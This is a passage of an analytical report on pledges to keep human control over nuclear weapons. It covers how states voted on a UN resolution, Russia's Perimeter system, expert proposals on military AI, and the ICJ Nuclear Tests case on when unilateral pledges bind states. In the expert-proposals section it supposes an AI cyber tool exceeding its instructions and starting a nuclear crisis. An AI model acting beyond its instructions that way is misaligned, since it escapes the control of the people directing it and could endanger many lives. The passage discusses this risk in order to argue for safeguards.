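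So the votes are not evidence that the three governments plan to hand any nuclear decision to a machine. They do weaken the promise, because other states now have less reason to think that making it commits a government to supporting it in public. The three could have abstained and given the same explanation, which would have registered their complaint about benefits without voting with North Korea against human control.

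### Russia and Perimeter

Russia's stated reason was procedural. According to RSIS, Russia considered a General Assembly debate premature until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the subject among themselves. This reason would be easier to accept if such talks were under way, but the major nuclear powers are not negotiating on how to apply human control.

Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with some versions of the promise. In the usual account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and it would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check its links to the military high command. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. On their order, rockets would fly across the country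 and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

If this account is right, Perimeter meets the Lima standard, because the officers in the bunker make the decision. It would not meet Britain's 2022 promise of "human political control", because the officers are not political leaders. It is less clear whether it meets the wider three-country wording. The officers would execute the launch, but a machine would supply the most important information, that their own government no longer exists.

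The resolution's phrase about systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" may be the most awkward for Russia. Perimeter doesn't decide to launch, but it does determine when someone must make that decision and who that person is. RSIS does not report that Russia raised this point. Even so, a government with such a system has good reason not to publish a policy on exactly how it divides the work between people and machines.

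### China, India and Pakistan

China abstained on a resolution that quoted its statement from Lima. RSIS says only that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear states. The abstention is consistent with accepting the principle but disliking the request for details, and China has long resisted calls for more openness about its nuclear forces. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, so the abstention did not mean that China had retreated from the general idea.

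Pakistan argued that the resolution was too narrow, because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems too. It also said that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and how much they reveal about them. Pakistan had already accepted more on paper than China or India by endorsing the Seoul blueprint.

India made its own promise of human control in February 2026, after the vote. Like the Lima sentence, it covers only the decision.

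| State | Human control promise | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing | No |
| Pakistan | The same wording, through the Seoul blueprint | Abstained |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | A looser statement of its own | No |
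| Israel, North Korea | None known | No |

### Israel and North Korea

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on who controls them. This probably explains its vote better than any view about AI does.

North Korea's case is more worrying. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike automatically and immediately if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law is meant to deter a strike aimed at Kim Jong Un. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, so people would still carry out the launch. But of the nine nuclear-armed states, North Korea has come closest to announcing the kind of arrangement that the human control promise is supposed to prevent, and no one has reported any effort to get North Korea to make that promise.

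### The conferences of 2026

The United States and France, which had voted no, soon did part of what the Assembly had urged. Both included statements on human control in their national reports at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April and May 2026, the kind of forum the Assembly had in mind for voluntary reporting. The two governments affirmed the principle in these reports but did not specify which tasks people must perform or how anyone would know if they had stopped.

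States without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure it. They warned about AI in command systems and explicitly in early warning, which the Lima sentence leaves out. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 72 countries attended as signatories or observers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

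All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway. She pointed to a new British inquiry into veterans of the country's nuclear tests and to wider compensation for victims of French tests. These concessions to people the two governments had harmed do not change how either government runs its nuclear forces.

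The conference's call adds to the number of states in favour of human control, but none of the 75 parties has nuclear weapons, so none could violate such a pledge. They resemble the countries without missiles that joined the anti-satellite pledge. Their best hope is to keep asking, in the Assembly and elsewhere, questions that nuclear states find awkward to leave unanswered.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

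The most specific ideas have come from outside government. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Sisson's main proposal was that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a similar ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command, and a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and health care.

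This would cover a risk that no version of the human control promise addresses. The existing pledges are about a state's own weapons, but an AI system could also start a nuclear crisis by breaking into a rival's network. The rival might have minutes to work out whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of an attack. A Chinese president who kept perfect control of China's missiles would still be in danger from an American cyber tool that exceeded its instructions, and an American president would face the same danger from a Chinese tool.

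The rule would be very difficult to enforce. A government that finds an intruder in its command network may not learn who sent it, let alone whether a person approved the operation. The rule would also permit the same attack if a human ordered it, and a deliberate attack on nuclear command could be at least as dangerous as an accidental one. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would have the simplicity Schelling recommended, and victims would not need to guess whether a machine had acted alone. But both militaries may want to keep the option of making such attacks.

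Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. This addresses the weakness of the Lima statement. A definition might specify, for example, how much time and what independent evidence a person must have before approving a warning. Neither government could verify that the other was following it, but each would at least know what the other had claimed to do.

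His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software reacted to suspicious activity and the other's software treated the reaction as an attack, officers could use the hotline to explain that the first move had been unauthorised or that they were still investigating. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to later that month might become such a hotline, though Yuyuan Tantian's account of the November agenda was mostly about runaway models. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

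A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The accidents that Sisson and Jiang describe would leave only minutes to respond, so a useful hotline would need officers on both sides who are allowed to say "this was not an order" before their leaders have met.

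## When a pledge becomes law: France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests

International law allows a government to bind itself by making a public promise. The statements on human control of nuclear weapons, the American anti-satellite pledge and China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first could therefore be legally binding, even though none of them is a treaty. The leading case on such promises began as a dispute over French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

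### Two lawsuits and a series of French statements

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Australia complained that radioactive fallout had landed on its territory, about 6,000 kilometres away. France answered that the amount was negligible and harmless.

Australia and New Zealand each sued France on 9 May 1973. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) records that Australia wanted the judges to declare further atmospheric tests illegal and order France to stop them. The French government replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue its side. In June 1973 the Court ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France went ahead with two more series of tests, in 1973 and 1974.

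French officials then began saying that these tests were coming to an end. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events, be the last of this type". President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said at a press conference on 25 July that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

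In September, Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that France still seemed to be reserving the right to test in the atmosphere, and that Australia had nothing "in legal terms" to protect it.

The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed with him. It held on 20 December that the French statements had created a legal obligation to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The obligation gave Australia what it wanted, so the judges voted nine to six to end the case without ruling on whether the tests had been legal. New Zealand's case ended the same way.

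### Why the statements bound France

The Court reasoned that a public declaration becomes a legal undertaking if the state making it intends to be bound by its terms. States make many declarations without this intention, so judges have to look for it in the words and the circumstances. They should also read the words narrowly when a state is limiting its own freedom to act.

Unlike a treaty, a promise of this kind is binding even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. It can be spoken or written.

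A pledge binds a state only if the speaker has the authority to commit it. The Court had no doubt that the French president had that authority. It treated his statements and those of his ministers as a whole, so it could set aside the embassy's qualification about "the normal course of events", because the president and the defence minister had later spoken without it.

The obligation rests on good faith, the same principle that obliges states to keep their treaties. Other governments may rely on a binding declaration and are entitled to insist that the state that made it respect it. The Court concluded that France had addressed the whole world, must have expected others to rely on its words, and could not have kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

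The finding that France intended to bind itself is the hardest part of the judgment to accept. No French official had said that the promise was legally binding, and France maintained throughout that its tests were lawful. The judges inferred the intention largely from what other governments could reasonably take the statements to mean. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, acknowledged that it is often hard to tell whether an obligation comes from what a state intended or from the expectations it raised.

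### The judges who objected

In his dissenting opinion, Judge de Castro (1974) accepted that the French statements were clear, formal and serious, but thought they might only tell the public what the government planned to do. He argued that a state giving up a freedom for good, especially in national defence, must show plainly that it means to. He saw no sign that France wished to create an obligation with the force of a treaty, and believed it regarded its statements as political.

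Four other dissenters, Judges Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock, criticized how the Court had disposed of the case. Australia had asked for a ruling that the tests were illegal, which would have covered the 12 tests France carried out after the lawsuit began. France's promise applied only to 1975 and later years, so it did not address those tests. The Court had also told the parties to argue only about jurisdiction and whether the claim was admissible. It then decided the case on a different question without hearing either side on it, and found that France, which had rejected its authority, had a new legal obligation.

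Even the majority was less united than the vote suggests. Judge Gros wrote that his opinion did not rest on the Court's reasoning. Judge Forster thought the case had been without object from the start, and he found nothing in the French statements that implied "the least abandonment" of France's sovereignty over its defence. That view is hard to reconcile with the Court's finding that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests.

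De Castro's reading of French intentions is the more natural one. The statements mostly describe technical progress, and the foreign minister told the UN only that France had reached a stage where it could continue testing underground. The best evidence for the majority's view is the defence minister's exchange in October, when he had an obvious chance to restore the qualification and didn't. The French government also knew that the case was still open, as de Castro conceded, and could have guessed how the judges might use its words.

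The outcome was convenient for the Court too. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the Court chose not to confront the question of illegality and that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. That fear was realistic, since France had already disregarded the interim order.

France has not tested in the atmosphere since 1974. But before the judges ruled, it was already preparing to test underground in 1975, so its record doesn't show that the legal obligation restrained it.

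### New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case

Each 1974 judgment allowed the country that had sued to ask the court to examine the situation if something affected the judgment's "basis". New Zealand made such a request on 21 August 1995, after France announced its final series of underground tests. New Zealand had few alternatives, because France had withdrawn in 1974 from the agreement under which Australia and New Zealand had sued.

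The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) recounts New Zealand's argument that its original complaint had been about radioactive contamination from any nuclear test. In 1974 people had believed that underground tests were safe, but New Zealand now had evidence that Mururoa atoll was weakening and might split, releasing waste into the sea. It added that environmental law had developed since 1974 and now required France to assess the danger before testing.

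France replied that the 1974 case concerned only atmospheric tests. It added that its promise had two inseparable parts, to stop atmospheric explosions and to move testing underground, so an underground test could hardly break it. France carried out the first test on 5 September, six days before the hearings began.

On 22 September the International Court of Justice dismissed the request because it fell outside the terms of the 1974 clause. The Court would presumably have ruled differently if France had resumed atmospheric testing.

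New Zealand's environmental concern may have been justified, but the French promise did not cover it. A pledge does not cover more when it becomes law. For example, if the American anti-satellite pledge were legally binding, it would still not stop the United States from placing weapons in orbit.

### How later rulings narrowed the rule

In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the line ran through Mali's capital, Bamako. Burkina Faso later argued that the remark had bound Mali to the commission's proposals. Mali called it a witticism of the kind leaders make at press conferences.

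The International Court of Justice sided with Mali in the 1986 *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)*. The judges observed that the two countries could easily have signed a formal agreement to accept the commission's findings, but had not. France's position in 1974 was different, because negotiating an end to its tests would have undermined its claim that they were lawful.

They also called for "even greater caution" when a declaration has no particular recipient. This is hard to reconcile with the 1974 decision, since France had supposedly addressed the whole world. The call for caution matters for pledges of military restraint because governments usually address those to everyone as well.

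The Commission's guiding principles of 2006 drew these rulings together. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office. Others may do so within their field if the state has authorised them. The Court had made this point earlier that year in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The declaration must be "stated in clear and specific terms", and any doubt about its scope counts in favour of the state that made it. Judges should also consider how other states reacted.

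A state can't withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, but it can withdraw one for good reason. The Commission listed three things to consider:

- what the declaration itself provides about withdrawal
- how far other states have relied on it
- whether circumstances have fundamentally changed

The Commission also commented on the five nuclear powers' 1995 promises to non-nuclear states. Many of the countries those promises were meant to protect doubted that they were binding, and the Commission thought the content of the statements justified the doubt. Of the examples it studied, these promises are the closest to today's nuclear pledges.

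In 2018 the Court also rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate over giving it access to the Pacific. Chile had annexed Bolivia's coast more than 130 years earlier (Gurmendi Dunkelberg, 2019). Bolivia relied on a long series of agreements and Chilean declarations, but the Court found that the wording of the declarations did not suggest a legal undertaking and that there was no evidence Chile had intended one (International Court of Justice, 2018).

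### Testing four modern pledges

No court has ruled on any of the four pledges in the table, so the answers are predictions of how judges would probably apply these principles.

| Pledge | Speaker | Wording | Intention to be legally bound | Withdrawal | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Vice president, with a White House fact sheet; probably enough | Clear and specific | Weak signs | No terms; would need a good reason if binding | Probably not; moderately sure |
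| US, British and French text on human control, 2022 | Three governments in a joint conference paper; probably enough | Unclear about which actions are "critical" | Weak signs; presented as existing policy | No terms | Very probably not; fairly sure |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Two presidents; clearly enough | Affirms a "need" but promises nothing | None visible | Nothing definite to withdraw | No; very sure |
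| China's no-first-use pledge, since 1964 | The Chinese government, many times; clearly enough | Clear and unconditional | Mixed signs | No terms, though "at any time" suggests permanence | Leaning no; unsure |

The US–China statement is the easiest to judge. It came from Biden and Xi, the most senior speakers, but "the need to maintain human control" is not a promise, even from them. They were also in the same room and could have signed an agreement if they had wanted an obligation. The court rejected Burkina Faso's argument in 1986 for the same reason.

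The three-country text has more substance. A judge might find that its core, a human decision before any nuclear launch, is clear enough to bind. But the text describes human control as long-standing policy, and de Castro thought France had only described its policy in 1974. The rest of the text depends on undefined words, which a court would read in the governments' favour.

The American anti-satellite pledge is worded more precisely than anything France said in 1974. The vice president announced it, and vice presidents are not on the Commission's list of officials who can automatically bind a state. That is probably only a minor obstacle to treating the pledge as binding, since the White House published it in the name of the United States.

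The main difficulty is showing that the United States intended to be legally bound. It presented its pledge as a step towards an international norm, and both the UN resolution it promoted and its ally France treated a binding rule as still to come. This suggests that neither government thought the law had changed.

The circumstances also differed in that France was responding in 1974, if indirectly, to two governments that had sued it and asked for exactly this assurance. Nobody had brought a comparable claim against the United States. Still, the Court found an obligation in 1974 with little direct evidence that France wanted one, so another court might do the same.

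China's pledge is the hardest to assess. China has repeated it to the whole world for decades, in almost absolute terms. But Chinese officials usually call it a policy, which suggests that it is not legally binding. China's repeated proposals for a treaty on the subject also suggest this, though less strongly than they seem to, because China might want a treaty mainly to bind other states. China already made the promise to Russia in a 2001 treaty.

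The Commission's emphasis on reliance also makes a pledge easier to withdraw lawfully when rivals don't believe it, even though that is when they would most like a legal guarantee. American planners don't trust China's pledge and prepare for Chinese first use, so the United States could hardly claim to have relied on the pledge.

### Whether legal force would help

A government would find it harder to drop a binding pledge as abruptly as the Soviet Union dropped its nuclear testing pledge in 1961. Under the Commission's principles, it would have to give a good reason, such as a change in circumstances, and states that had relied on the pledge could object that it was breaking the law. Its own legal advisers might object as well. Breaking the pledge would then carry some penalty beyond what voters impose, which seems to be little or nothing.

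The extra penalty is limited. The Court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and France showed that a state can withdraw its consent once the lawsuits start. France also kept testing in defiance of the interim order. The risk of losing a case in The Hague is unlikely to stop a government that thinks a weapons test is vital to its security.

The main objection is that legal risk encourages vagueness. An International Law Commission report records the view that governments should be able to speak "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments". If clear and specific words can bind a state, its foreign ministry can stay vague by affirming a need, describing a policy or keeping a phrase like "in the normal course of events". Rivals would then learn less from the pledge than from a precise promise with no legal force.

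American presidents have a further reason for caution, since claiming that a speech had legally bound the country would invite the complaint that they had bypassed the Senate.

There is little evidence that the 1974 decision has had this effect. The Lima sentence is vague, but China's earlier reluctance to discuss the subject at all explains the wording better than fear of a court does. The anti-satellite pledge is precise, so its drafters evidently did not think precision was too dangerous. They had little to fear, because the later rulings make it unlikely that a court will find an obligation a government did not want. Governments can therefore make clear political promises with little legal risk, but those promises give their rivals no legal guarantee.

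A government that wants to be bound by its pledge can declare in one sentence that the pledge is a legal undertaking. That would settle most of the argument about its intention, and no other state would have to agree. None of the four pledges contains such a sentence. Since it would be so easy to add, its absence is fairly good evidence that the governments wanted to remain legally free to change course.

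Pledges can also lead to law more slowly, by being copied. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast. His proclamation could not impose duties on other countries, but some made similar claims, and by 1958 a treaty had adopted the idea. Coastal states followed Truman's example because each gained something by doing so. Copying a pledge of restraint means giving something up, and the countries whose agreement matters most to an anti-satellite rule have not followed the American pledge.

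A state could apply the 1974 rule more modestly by making only the terms of withdrawal binding. The United States, for example, could keep its anti-satellite pledge as a political promise but legally commit to giving six months' notice before any destructive test. The Commission's principles allow for this because they give weight to what a declaration says about withdrawal. The military would keep the right to test, and other governments would have time to react, which they did not have in 1961.
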